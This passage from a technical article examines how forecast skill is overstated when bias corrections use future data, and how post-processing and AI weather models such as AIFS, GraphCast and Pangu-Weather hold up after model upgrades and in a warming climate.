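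Real-time forecasts had a similar problem. They averaged slightly too warm in 2012–2014, according to *How Good Have ENSO Forecasts Been Lately?*, an article from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University.

Removing the linear trend afterwards reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them, and it improved skill only in the models with warm biases and large trend errors. This would be harder in real time, because forecasters would have to assume that the past trend continues.

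### Fair and unfair bias correction

*Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a changing bias affects estimates of skill. It used nine dynamical models, which simulate the physics of the ocean and atmosphere, and averaged ten members from each. The training period was 1982–1998 and the test period was 1999–2015. The study compared several ways of turning the forecasts into departures from normal.

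They call a correction "unfair" if it uses observations from after the forecast began, which no real-time forecaster could have. This includes averaging later forecasts, because those forecasts start from later observations. The last three columns of the table show a worked example in which a model's bias changes once, at the start of 1999. They give the share of that change that each method removes from forecasts for three years. The moving averages include only completed years.

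| Method | Average that it subtracts | 2000 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Model forecasts for 1982–1998 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair-sliding | Model forecasts for the latest 17 years | 6% | 35% | 94% |
| Fair-all | All earlier model forecasts | 6% | 26% | 48% |
| Unfair | Model forecasts for 1999–2015 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfair, cross-validated | Model forecasts for 1999–2015, except the years around the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

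Another method, "biased", subtracts the observed average for 1982–1998. This leaves all of the model's bias in the forecasts, including the part that existed before 1999.

The effect on the average error is simple to calculate. Let B₁ be a model's bias in the training period and B₂ its bias in the test period. Risbey and colleagues express the observations relative to the same years as the forecasts, so any change in the real climate cancels out of the error:

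- Average error after fair correction = B₂ − B₁
- Average error after unfair correction = B₂ − B₂ = 0

Unfair correction hides any change in bias, however large. The score is still a useful estimate of how skilful the model would be without that bias, but users should not expect to achieve it in practice.

In the Niño3.4 region, the ocean cooled slightly between the two periods, while most models' biases became warmer. The biases changed more at longer lead times, and beyond three months this change accounted for most of the difference between the fair and unfair forecasts. Six months ahead, the fair forecasts from one model, FLOR-B, were about 1 °C too warm on average, which is twice the threshold for El Niño.

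#### Why cross-validation can still use the future

The World Meteorological Organization's guidelines describe cross-validation as best practice for bias correction. Cross-validation leaves out the forecast being scored when estimating its correction, but later forecasts can still contribute to that estimate.

If the target year is 2005 and the developer leaves out 2002 to 2008, the correction uses 1999–2001 and 2009–2015. All ten years have the new bias, so their average removes it almost completely. A forecaster in 2005 would have had only the years up to 2004, most of them from before the change.

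Risbey and colleagues tried leaving out one, three, five and seven years, and the width of the gap made little difference. Even with seven years left out, the forecasts were almost identical to those with the plain unfair correction. A wider gap reduces the effect of similarity between neighbouring years, but the correction still uses later years, which a forecaster would not have had. To avoid this, the developer has to estimate each correction from earlier years only, as the sliding and growing averages do.

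Unfair methods are common partly because hindcast records are short. Using every available year gives a steadier estimate of the bias, which is sensible when a centre corrects its next forecast, but measuring skill on those same years can overstate the skill. Risbey and colleagues note that much of the assessed value of seasonal forecasts for Australian farming comes from hindcasts corrected in this way, so the forecasts farmers receive may be less skilful than those studies suggest.

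### Dynamical models against a simple regression

As a baseline, Risbey and colleagues used a linear regression that predicts the future Niño3.4 index from its current value alone:

future index = a × current index + b

They estimated a and b separately for each starting month and lead time. The equation contains no physics and no information about winds or deeper water.

Each dynamical model was compared with the regression using a random walk skill score. The model gains a point each time its forecast is closer to the observed value than the regression's, and loses a point each time it is further away. Dividing the total by the number of forecasts gives a score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means the model's forecast is closer half the time, and 0.6 means it is closer 80% of the time. The score doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a model can score well and still make some very bad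 forecasts.

If the comparisons were independent, a model with no real advantage would score within ±1.96/√n 95% of the time, where n is the number of forecasts. For 204 monthly forecasts, the range is ±0.14, which corresponds to winning between 43% and 57% of the comparisons. But El Niño changes slowly, so consecutive forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. Barnston and Tippett estimated that their monthly Niño3.4 data gave one independent case every 7.4 months. If the same applied here, the 204 forecasts would amount to only about 28 independent comparisons, and a model would need to win about 69% of the time to show a clear advantage.

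With fair correction, no dynamical model was clearly better than the regression overall. Three months ahead, two Canadian models (CanCM3 and CanCM4i), GEM-NEMO and SEAS5 did about as well as the regression, and the others were somewhat worse. SEAS5 was the best at short lead times but had no detectable advantage by six months. The sliding and growing averages gave better results than the fixed 1982–1998 average, as expected if they included part of the new bias. Results were broadly similar against a second baseline, which predicted categories instead of temperatures.

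With unfair correction, the models that had been worse than the regression matched it. Risbey and colleagues also compared the two corrections on the same forecasts from each model. Six months ahead, the unfair correction gave more accurate forecasts for every model except CanCM4i. For the models with the largest changes in bias, it was more accurate in about 80% of the comparisons, a difference that would be clear even with only 28 independent cases.

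The choice of correction also changed the ranking of the models. Six months ahead, FLOR-A and another model from the same US laboratory, aer04, were among the best with unfair correction and among the worst with fair correction. The ranking varied much less among the three fair methods. Unfair correction gives the most help to the models whose biases changed most, although some researchers defend it because it treats all models alike. A centre that chose a model using unfair correction could therefore pick one that does badly in real time, much as the validation scores favoured linear regression in the US temperature study.

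Most of the forecasts in the test period were still hindcasts, because the models did not switch to real-time runs until 2011 or 2014. The fair scores include the effect of an outdated correction, but for most of the test period they leave out any loss of skill from switching to real-time runs.

#### When a changing bias looks like skill

Risbey and colleagues expected the dynamical models to do better at predicting the onset of an event, because onset involves processes that a simple regression does not represent. The fairly corrected models beat the regression at all lead times for El Niño, but did about as well or slightly worse for La Niña.

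They then swapped the periods, correcting the models with data from 1999–2016 and testing them on 1982–1998. The advantage for El Niño disappeared, and the models became better than the regression at predicting La Niña.

The direction of the bias explains the reversal. The corrected forecasts drifted too warm in the original test, which helped them predict a warming ocean, and too cold when the periods were exchanged, which helped them predict cooling. The El Niño test included only about half a dozen onset forecasts, so a few events could also have affected the result. A model with a warm bias will predict more El Niños, including some that do not happen, but the test did not count these false alarms because it covered only events that occurred.

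### Hard decades and few events

A low real-time score may mean that El Niño was harder to predict in those years, so it does not prove that a model's bias has changed. In *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012) examined 12 dynamical and eight statistical models. Their real-time skill was somewhat lower than that of less advanced models in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers attribute this to 2002–2011 being a more difficult period to predict, as hindcasts for 1981–2011 indicated.

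Statistical models that use only observations offer a useful check, because changes in a dynamical model's bias cannot affect them. *Enhancing the ENSO Predictability beyond the Spring Barrier* reports that six-month forecasts from a regression based on tropical conditions had a correlation of 0.76 with the observed Niño3.4 index for 1980–1999, but only 0.60 for 2000–2018. The volume of warm water along the equator, a common early sign of El Niño, was useful up to six months ahead before 2000 but only up to three months ahead afterward.

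Even that difference could be due to chance. The two periods contain about 32 and 31 independent cases, at one every 7.4 months. A standard test for the difference between two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.25. Two decades include too few El Niño events to establish a moderate change in predictability.

Longer hindcasts provide better evidence. In *Seasonal Forecasts of the Twentieth Century*, Weisheimer, Befort and colleagues (2020) ran one version of ECMWF's model for every year from 1901 to 2010, taking all the starting data from a single reanalysis. They measured the correlation between the forecasts and the reanalysis in moving 30-year windows. For winter forecasts made in November, skill was high early and late in the century and lower in between. In the 1930s to 1960s, the correlation for the air-pressure pattern that accompanies El Niño fell below about 0.8.

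Poor observations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because skill was also high at the start of the century, when observations were even scarcer. Weisheimer and colleagues suggest that the climate system became less predictable. Weisheimer, Balmaseda and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of ENSO Forecast Skill in 2‐Year Global Reforecasts*, found a similar drop in skill during the 1930s to 1950s in two-year forecasts. Operational hindcasts usually cover only 20 to 30 years, so the whole set may come from a period that was unusually easy or difficult to forecast.

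Difficult years cannot explain the gap between fair and unfair correction, however, because both versions use the same forecasts of the same months and differ only in the average that is subtracted. Difficult years could explain part of a gap between a dynamical model and a regression, even over the same months, because a change in the ocean might affect one kind of forecast more than the other.

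Reporting the correlation and the average error separately also helps distinguish a period that is harder to predict from a change in bias. If forecasts have no bias and the best possible amplitude, R² is the square of the correlation, so a fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.60 lowers R² from 0.58 to 0.36. A new constant bias of 0.47 standard deviations would lower R² by the same amount but leave the correlation at 0.76. Updating the correction could remove the bias, but it would not restore skill lost to a less predictable ocean.

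## Weather post-processing after the forecast model is upgraded

The biases in El Niño forecasts changed while the forecast model stayed the same. Weather centres also upgrade their models, which can alter the errors that a post-processing step has learned to correct. The German weather service (DWD) upgraded its regional model four times in 2024 (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025, *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*).

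Corrections trained on an earlier version of a forecast model can still help after an upgrade. Such corrections for German wind gusts and for ECMWF's global temperature forecasts still improved on the raw forecasts on average. How well a correction transfers depends on how much of the old model's error remains in the new one.

### A correction for a bias that no longer exists

Suppose a forecast model runs 1.5 °C too warm at one station, and the post-processing step has learned to subtract 1.5 °C. The random part of the error has a variance of 4 °C². The table shows what happens after two possible upgrades.

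| | Raw bias (°C) | Raw squared error (°C²) | Corrected bias (°C) | Corrected squared error (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | +1.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Upgrade halves the bias | +0.75 | 4.56 | −0.75 | 4.56 |
| Upgrade removes the bias | 0 | 4.00 | −1.5 | 6.25 |

If the upgrade removes the bias, the raw forecasts improve and the corrected ones become 1.5 °C too cold. People who receive only the corrected forecasts would see the squared error rise by 56%. If the upgrade halves the bias, the correction makes no difference to the squared error. The old correction still helps if more than half of the old bias remains, or if the bias has grown.

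Upgrades can also change an ensemble's spread. Many post-processing methods widen an ensemble whose members are too close together. If the new version already has a realistic spread, the old correction makes the forecasts too uncertain.

### German wind gusts from 2010 to 2023

DWD's regional ensemble has 20 members and forecasts up to 21 hours ahead. Lerch and colleagues published its forecasts from December 2010 to June 2023, together with observations from 170 stations. Three upgrades in that period changed the errors sharply:

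- **March 2017:** DWD introduced a new method of estimating the starting conditions, and began to take the conditions at the edges of the region from its global ICON ensemble.
- **May 2018:** It reduced the grid spacing from 2.8 to 2.2 km, enlarged the region and updated the terrain.
- **February 2021:** It replaced the regional model, COSMO, with a regional version of ICON on the same grid spacing.

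*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) follows eight post-processing methods through all three upgrades. The methods were trained on data from 2010–2015 and then, without retraining, forecast gusts 18 hours ahead at 166 stations from 2016 to 2023.

The study scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-valued forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. At each date, the researchers identified a set of methods that could still be the best, judged by average score since 2016. A method leaves the set when there is strong evidence that another has done better, and it can return if that evidence weakens.

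The simplest methods used only the gust forecasts. One of them, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), calculates the centre and width of a probability distribution from the ensemble's mean and spread. The more complex methods also used forecasts of other weather variables. The table shows how each method performed at individual stations.

| Method | Extra variables | Place among the possible best methods |
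|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | No | Lost at most stations within the first year |
| EMOS, member-by-member correction, isotonic regression | No | Lost fairly quickly |
| Boosted EMOS, quantile forest | Yes | Lost at more and more stations until early 2021 |
| Histogram network | Yes | Regained at some stations after February 2021 |
| Distributional regression network | Yes | Kept at almost all stations, but lost at some in the last year |
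| Bernstein quantile network | Yes | Kept at almost all stations throughout |

These dates do not show that the upgrades caused the losses. A method that was slightly worse from the start would also drop out once enough forecasts had accumulated. When Arnold and colleagues averaged the scores over all stations, the methods dropped out in the same order as Schulz and Lerch had ranked them in 2022 on 2010–2016 data. The ranking from before the upgrades largely held afterwards, unlike in the US temperature study, where the random forest overtook linear regression.

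The return of methods to the set is better evidence of an effect. At 55 stations, some methods that had dropped out became competitive again towards the end of the period, and the average number of methods in the set rose after the February 2021 upgrade. At the Kiel lighthouse, EMOS, isotonic regression and the histogram network all returned after long absences. A method has to perform about as well as the leaders for some time to return, so the leading networks probably lost part of their advantage at these stations. At another 55 stations, at least one method repeatedly left and returned, so some of the later changes may also be due to chance.

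These sets rank the methods but do not measure how much accuracy each one lost. Lerch and colleagues report scores from a separate test, in which they trained three versions of EMOS on data from 2010–2020 and tested them on 12-hour gust forecasts from 2021–2023. DWD switched to ICON about six weeks into the test period, so nearly all the test forecasts came from a model that was not in the training data.

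| Forecast | Inputs | CRPS (m/s) | Improvement over raw | Observations within the forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Gusts | 1.120 | – | 67.9% |
| EMOS | Gusts | 0.972 | 13% | 92.0% |
| Boosted EMOS | 55 weather variables | 0.928 | 17% | 89.4% |
| Boosted EMOS with surroundings | The same, plus averages and variation over the surrounding area | 0.878 | 22% | 89.5% |

Ideally, 90.5% of observations would fall within the forecast range. The raw ICON ensemble was far too narrow, so a correction that had learned to widen COSMO's forecasts still helped. The methods with more inputs also still outperformed those with fewer. The scores do not show how much better the methods would have done if trained on ICON forecasts.

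### Neural networks trained with and without upgrades in their data

When a new version has been running for a year or two, developers can train on its forecasts alone or add forecasts from older versions. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) tested both options on the German record in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*. They used a distributional regression network, which takes weather forecasts as inputs and predicts the centre and width of a gust distribution.

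The networks trained on forecasts from several model versions had an extra input for each major upgrade, which switched from 0 to 1 on the day of the change. This flag lets a network learn what differs between versions while still using the older forecasts to learn what the versions have in common.

| Test period | Model version in the test | Shorter training period | Longer training period |
|---|---|---|---|
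| 2020 | COSMO, after the 2018 upgrade | May 2018 – December 2019 (about 102,000 cases) | December 2010 – December 2019 (about 564,000 cases) |
| July 2022 – June 2023 | ICON | February 2021 – June 2022 (about 83,000 cases) | March 2017 – June 2022 (about 324,000 cases) |

(The paper's text gives March 2017 as the start of the shorter period for the 2020 test, but its table gives May 2018, which fits the number of cases.)

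In both tests, the longer training period gave slightly better forecasts of whether gusts would exceed 25 knots. The gain came mainly from telling windy and calm situations apart more clearly, especially around midday. Adding the latest observed gusts as inputs gave a larger gain in the first few hours.

In preliminary tests, Primo and colleagues found the opposite for EMOS, which did better when trained only on data since the last upgrade than on a longer record with version flags. EMOS has four coefficients for each station and lead time, and 585 days of forecasts were probably enough to estimate them. A neural network has far more parameters, so it can gain more from extra cases even if some are out of date.

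These gains also level off. Training one network on all lead times and both daily forecast runs gave it 38 times as many cases but improved the forecasts only slightly.

The tests do not cover the first months after an upgrade. Even the networks with shorter training periods had learned from more than a year of forecasts from the version on which they were tested. On the first day of a new version, no training cases carry its flag, so the network cannot have learned what changed.

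### ECMWF's transformer and a larger ensemble

In 2021, ECMWF researchers tested a harder transfer, from 11-member hindcasts to 51-member real-time forecasts, across two model upgrades. *Improving Medium-Range Ensemble Weather Forecasts with Hierarchical Ensemble Transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) introduced PoET, a neural network that forecasters later used for live sub-seasonal predictions.

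The post-processing model was trained on hindcasts for 2000–2016, with ERA5 as the target, and validated on those for 2017 and 2018. ECMWF had produced all of these hindcasts in 2020. The model was then tested on 104 real-time forecasts from 2021, up to four days ahead. ECMWF upgraded its forecast model in May and October that year, and the May upgrade increased the number of vertical levels in the ensemble to 137.

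#### How it accepts any number of members

A linear regression with a separate weight for each of 24 members has no weight for a 25th. PoET avoids this problem by applying the same learned filters to every member and using attention, a method of combining information according to calculated similarities:

1. The filters turn each member's weather maps into three sets of numbers, known as the query, the key and the value.
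2. The network compares each member's query with every member's key, which gives a similarity score for each pair.
3. It converts each member's scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. It averages the values of all members with these weights, applies another learned filter and adds the result to the member's own data.

The number of scores grows from 121 with 11 ensemble members to 2,601 with 51, but the number of learned parameters stays the same because the network calculates the scores afresh for each forecast. It calculates them at several spatial scales within a U-Net and outputs a corrected version of each member.

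A network trained on the noisier 11-member mean can accept 51 members, but it may rely too little on their mean. The effect is probably small in this test, because members usually do not spread far apart in the first four days.

*CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) uses a simpler method.

In that study, one trained network corrects each of the 51 ensemble members without information from the others. It works with any ensemble size, but it cannot use the agreement between members to judge how uncertain a forecast is.

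#### How much skill it kept

PoET improved the CRPS of the 2021 temperature forecasts by about 20% worldwide, at all lead times up to four days. The improvement for rainfall was about 2%, partly because the raw forecasts already had realistic probabilities.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also trained and tested PoET on ENS-10, a public set of ECMWF hindcasts in which the model version and ensemble size stay the same. This test provides a baseline for estimating how much skill PoET lost on temperature in the transfer. With ten members, PoET reduced the CRPS for temperature by 20%, from 0.733 to 0.583 °C. Compared with this baseline, PoET seems to have kept nearly all its benefit in 2021. The comparison is approximate because ENS-10 has a finer grid, covers different years and gives too much weight to the polar regions.

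The transfer did not succeed because of the transformer alone. The researchers also tested a member-by-member correction with three coefficients for each grid point, lead time and time of year:

corrected member = α + β × ensemble mean + γ × (member − ensemble mean)

Here α shifts the forecasts, β rescales the ensemble mean and γ adjusts the spread. This method also accepts any number of ensemble members. It improved the temperature forecasts by nearly as much as PoET did, and the rainfall forecasts by about 1%. The two methods helped in much the same places, and the researchers conclude that PoET had mostly learned the usual correction for each place. Such a correction still works well after upgrades that leave most local biases unchanged, as these apparently did.

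In parts of South America, Africa and Australia, PoET's temperature forecasts were worse than the raw ones. A bias also remained in these places after the correction, sometimes with the opposite sign. The researchers suggest this happened because weather patterns in 2021 differed from those in the training years. The upgrades could also have caused it, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

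### Rerunning the hindcasts

The most direct remedy is to rerun the hindcasts with each new model version and retrain the correction on them. In 2020, ECMWF ran 11-member hindcasts twice a week for each of the previous 20 years, or 440 forecast runs for every week of real-time forecasting.

A shorter set of hindcasts may also contain too few rare events. Vannitsem and colleagues note that for such events, or for small-scale weather, a longer record that spans model upgrades may be more useful. The German networks' results make this plausible, but Primo and colleagues had no hindcasts for comparison and leave the question for future work.

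### Rolling training windows and changing weights

Retraining regularly on the most recent forecasts takes fewer resources. Vannitsem and colleagues report that weather services typically favour small, rolling training sets because they are easier to store and process in time. The correction adapts as forecasts from the new version replace older ones in the training set, but it can be wrong in the meantime.

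A shorter window adapts faster but gives a noisier average, as with the corrections for El Niño forecasts. Suppose an upgrade removes a warm bias of 1.5 °C, the correction subtracts the average error over the window, and daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Window | Wrong correction after 30 days (°C) | After 60 days (°C) | After 360 days (°C) | Typical random error in the correction (°C) |
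|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 720 days | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Real errors on neighbouring days are correlated, so the noise is larger than the table shows. More complex corrections need longer windows because they have more parameters to estimate. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), EMOS often uses sliding windows, while machine-learning methods usually train once on a long, fixed period.

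*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that, for rainfall at four European airports and cities, a training window of about 720 days was close to the best for EMOS and another simple method. The paper's own method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution, used all the available data, between 1,500 and 3,000 days.

In 2020, Lang and colleagues compared training periods for EMOS and found that several years of data, regardless of upgrades, worked better than windows of only the most recent days. In the German result, EMOS did better without the older versions, but the data since the last upgrade still covered 19 months, much longer than a short sliding window. The two results are compatible if a few weeks of data is too little and forecasts from much older versions do more harm than good.

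Météo-France, the French weather service, also adjusts how much it relies on each forecast. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that averages raw and corrected forecasts and updates their weights after each observation. If an upgrade makes a correction unreliable, the raw forecast is still available and can gain weight.

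In the simplest version of this method, each forecast's weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its total squared error so far and η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose a correction lowers the squared error by 2.25 °C² a day for a year, and then an upgrade makes the correction raise the error by the same amount each day. The raw forecast would need another year to reach the same weight as the corrected one. If the totals cover only the latest 60 days, it would need 30 days. Météo-France has used a more advanced version with a 60-day window for several years.

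At 33 French stations in 2020–2023, the advanced version without the 60-day window had a root-mean-square error of 1.26 °C, compared with 1.37 °C for the best single forecast at each station and lead time, chosen with hindsight, and 1.41 °C for a plain average of all the forecasts. These scores cover the whole period, so they do not show how quickly the system recovered after upgrades.

The combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts it combines, so it cannot correct an error that all of them share. For ten days one December, nearly all the forecasts for Chamonix, in the Alps, were too warm. Pfitzner and colleagues therefore included low and high estimates from a corrected ensemble, and only the two lowest stayed close to the observed temperatures.

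### Calculating the new correction from the model change

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, propose calculating how an upgrade alters the correction, without rerunning the hindcasts on the new version. They use a linear correction:

corrected forecast = α + β × forecast

- β = standard deviation of the observations / standard deviation of the forecasts
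- α = mean of the observations − β × mean of the forecasts

The observations do not depend on the forecast model, so an upgrade changes the correct values of α and β only through the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts. Suppose the observations have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the old forecasts have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Then β is 0.80 and α is 0.40 °C. If an upgrade changes the forecasts' mean to 10.5 °C and their standard deviation to 4.5 °C, the old correction gives an average of 8.8 °C, which is 1.2 °C too cold. The correct values are now 0.89 for β and 0.67 °C for α.

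To estimate the new mean and standard deviation, the method treats the upgrade as a small addition to the old model's equations. Let y be the state of the atmosphere in the old model, F(y) its rate of change and Ψ(y) the part that the upgrade adds. The difference δy between the new and old forecasts then approximately follows

d(δy)/dt = F′(y) × δy + Ψ(y)

F′(y) describes how a small change in the state alters its rate of change. Both versions of the model start from the same conditions, so the difference between them, δy, starts at zero. Ψ(y) keeps adding to δy, and F′(y) makes it grow or shrink. The developer solves this equation along many old forecasts and averages the results to get the change in the mean and standard deviation, then uses those changes to calculate the new α and β.

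Demaeyer and Vannitsem tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 20 variables. In one experiment, the true friction coefficient was 0.10, the old model used 0.12 and the upgraded model used 0.11. The upgrade halved the error in the coefficient, but the old correction failed completely on the new forecasts, as in the earlier example, where a correction stops helping once half the bias is gone. For forecasts up to about four days ahead, the calculated correction worked almost as well as one trained on the new model's forecasts. Beyond that, even the correction trained on the new forecasts did not help.

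At longer lead times, a few extreme values of δy dominate the average, and the number of calculations needed for a reliable result grows exponentially. The method also requires a linearised version of the forecast model, and the upgrade must be small and possible to write as a formula. A new friction coefficient meets these conditions, but replacing COSMO with ICON would not.

The calculation needed only 20 old forecasts to give good results up to two days ahead. However, 20 hindcasts from the upgraded model also gave good estimates of α and β, so the calculation had no practical advantage in this test.

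## AI weather models in a climate warmer than their training data

An AI weather model replaces the physics-based forecast model instead of correcting its output. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so upgrades to another model can affect it only through its starting data. The climate keeps warming, however, and researchers can study the effect by running one trained model from the conditions of different decades.

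When tested in a warmer climate, AI models kept most of their short-range skill, but some of their forecasts drifted back towards the temperatures of their training years. The evidence on record-breaking weather is more mixed. ECMWF's physics-based model did better than AI models in an early comparison, but newer AI ensembles have forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

### How repeated steps can cool a warm forecast

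Developers train most of these models on ERA5, usually using data from 1979 onwards. A typical training case pairs the state of the atmosphere at one or two times with its state six hours later, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. To forecast ten days ahead, the model makes 40 six-hour predictions in a row, using each one as input for the next.

A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the outcomes that followed similar inputs. If the inputs leave out something important, that average partly reflects the training climate. For example, the 2024 version of ECMWF's AIFS took air temperature as an input but not sea-ice cover. Where ice has melted since the training years, open water keeps the air milder, but the model may still predict the colder air that used to lie over the ice.

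Small errors of this kind add up. If a forecast starts E degrees warmer than the training average and each step keeps a fraction k of that excess, the excess after n steps is

E × kⁿ

With E = 1.5 K and k = 0.992, one step cools the forecast by only 0.012 K, which would be hard to detect in a test of six-hour forecasts. After 40 steps, the forecast is 0.41 K too cold. This error builds up gradually, whereas a random forest's output has a fixed upper limit.

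### Forecasts started in 1955, 2023 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, carried out the first test of this kind. They took AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather without retraining them, and started a ten-day forecast on every day of three years:

- **1955:** The starting data came from ERA5. The year was about 1.4 K colder than 2023 and stood in for the pre-industrial climate.
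- **2023:** The starting data came from ECMWF's operational analysis.
- **2049:** The starting data came from a physics-based climate simulation, about 1.5 K warmer than 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than pre-industrial times.

They scored the forecasts against the same data sets that supplied the initial conditions. The table shows how far the global average near-surface temperature drifted from the reference over ten days.

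| Model | 1955 (K) | 2023 (K) | 2049 (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.4 |
| GraphCast | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

AIFS forecasts drifted towards the training climate as expected, warming in 1955 and cooling in 2049. Pangu-Weather's forecasts cooled in every climate. They cooled by 0.4 K more in 2049 than in 2023, the same increase as in AIFS, but they did not warm in 1955, so they only partly support the idea of a pull towards the training climate.

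GraphCast's global drift in 2049 was small because two larger errors, cooling over land and strong warming over the tropical oceans, partly offset each other. All three models cooled over land that year, in a pattern that closely resembled the temperature differences between 2049 and 2023. They also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice.

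The root-mean-square errors in 2049 were comparable to those in 2023. In 1955 they were larger, though the forecasts were still skilful. A small average bias adds little to this kind of error. If the error after ten days were 3 K, an added bias of 0.4 K would raise it only to 3.03 K. The bias matters more to someone who averages many forecasts to study a future climate, because averaging does not remove it.

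The 2049 test may have been slightly too easy for AIFS and GraphCast, because their developers had fine-tuned them on data from ECMWF's physics-based model and the simulation used a version of that same model. AIFS had lower errors in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in the first two days of its 2023 forecasts, and Rackow and colleagues suggest this overlap as the reason.

Using a different data source for each year could also have produced a false drift, so the researchers repeated the test with forecasts started only from the simulation, in years including 2020, 2025 and 2049. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049, which makes the warmer climate the most likely cause.

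### Winter forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

Forecasts of recent winters already have a cold bias. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined Pangu-Weather and a version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet over five winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. The models' training data ended in 2017 and 2015, respectively.

They also tested ACE2, a climate model from the research institute Ai2 that simulates decades at a time and takes carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its training data covered 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022, which left 1996–2010 for the test. All comparisons used ERA5 as the reference and covered daily temperatures from December to February over land, excluding Antarctica and Greenland.

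| Model | Forecast | Average bias (K) |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 2 days ahead | −0.35 |
| FourCastNet | 9 days ahead | −0.45 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2 days ahead | −0.26 |
| Pangu-Weather | 9 days ahead | −0.07 |
| ACE2 | Simulation of 1996–2010 | −0.35 |

The weather models were too cold over nearly all land areas, except for Asia in Pangu-Weather's nine-day forecasts. ACE2's cold bias relative to ERA5 was largest over North America, Europe and Russia.

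#### Matching the forecasts to past years

To express these biases in years, Landsberg and Barnes searched ERA5 for the five-year period whose temperatures most closely matched the weather models' forecasts for 2020–2025. The best match was generally 15 to 20 years earlier, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. For ACE2, they used 15-year periods and found a lag of 15 to 20 years overall and about 30 years in the eastern United States.

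A forecast that repeats the temperature from nine days before matched the correct period, but this is a very easy check because about 90% of its days are also in the observations.

The matching test cannot identify the cause of a bias, because where winters warm by 0.3 K per decade, any forecast 0.45 K too cold will resemble the climate of 15 years earlier. The weather forecasts also started from a US analysis but were scored against ERA5, so differences between those data sets could have contributed to the bias. Pangu-Weather's bias shrank between the second and ninth days, but it should have grown if the model was repeatedly pulling the forecast towards a colder climate.

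#### Where the bias is largest

Both models had a larger bias at the hottest temperatures than at the coldest. In nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet's hottest 10% of temperatures were 0.91 K too cold on average, while its coldest 10% had almost no bias. Pangu-Weather's hottest 10% were 0.34 K too cold and its coldest 10% were 0.12 K too warm. The training data contained two to three times as many temperatures cold enough to rank in the coldest 10% of recent winter temperatures as temperatures hot enough to rank in the hottest 10%. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models had too few examples of modern heat.

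Smoothing could produce a similar pattern, because models trained on squared error tend to make long-range forecasts too cool at the hot extreme and too warm at the cold extreme. A uniform cold bias of 0.45 K combined with 0.45 K of smoothing at each extreme would give errors of −0.90 K for the hottest temperatures and zero for the coldest, which is almost exactly FourCastNet's result.

ACE2's cold bias was larger at the cold end of the temperature range, and over much of the Northern Hemisphere the coldest winter temperatures had warmed faster than the hottest ones since 1940. The bias was also smaller in summer, when warming had been slower. This agreement between bias and past warming across regions, seasons and parts of the temperature range is stronger evidence of a pull towards the training climate than there is for the weather models.

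ACE2's cold bias is consistent with a pull towards the average of its training years, which was centred around 1975. The carbon dioxide input did not prevent the bias. It could have arisen without a failure to extrapolate, because the training data included years after 2010 and so covered a climate warmer than the one in the test.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model can have a small average bias and still fail on the rare days when temperatures exceed anything in its training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, found only a few that explicitly address record-breaking events.

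Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest early test, reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017 as the records. In 2020, ERA5 had 162,751 cases over land above the heat record, 32,991 below the cold record and 53,345 above the wind record. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells and lasts several days.

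One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The same happened in 2018.

The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

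#### Why a perfect average would also look too mild

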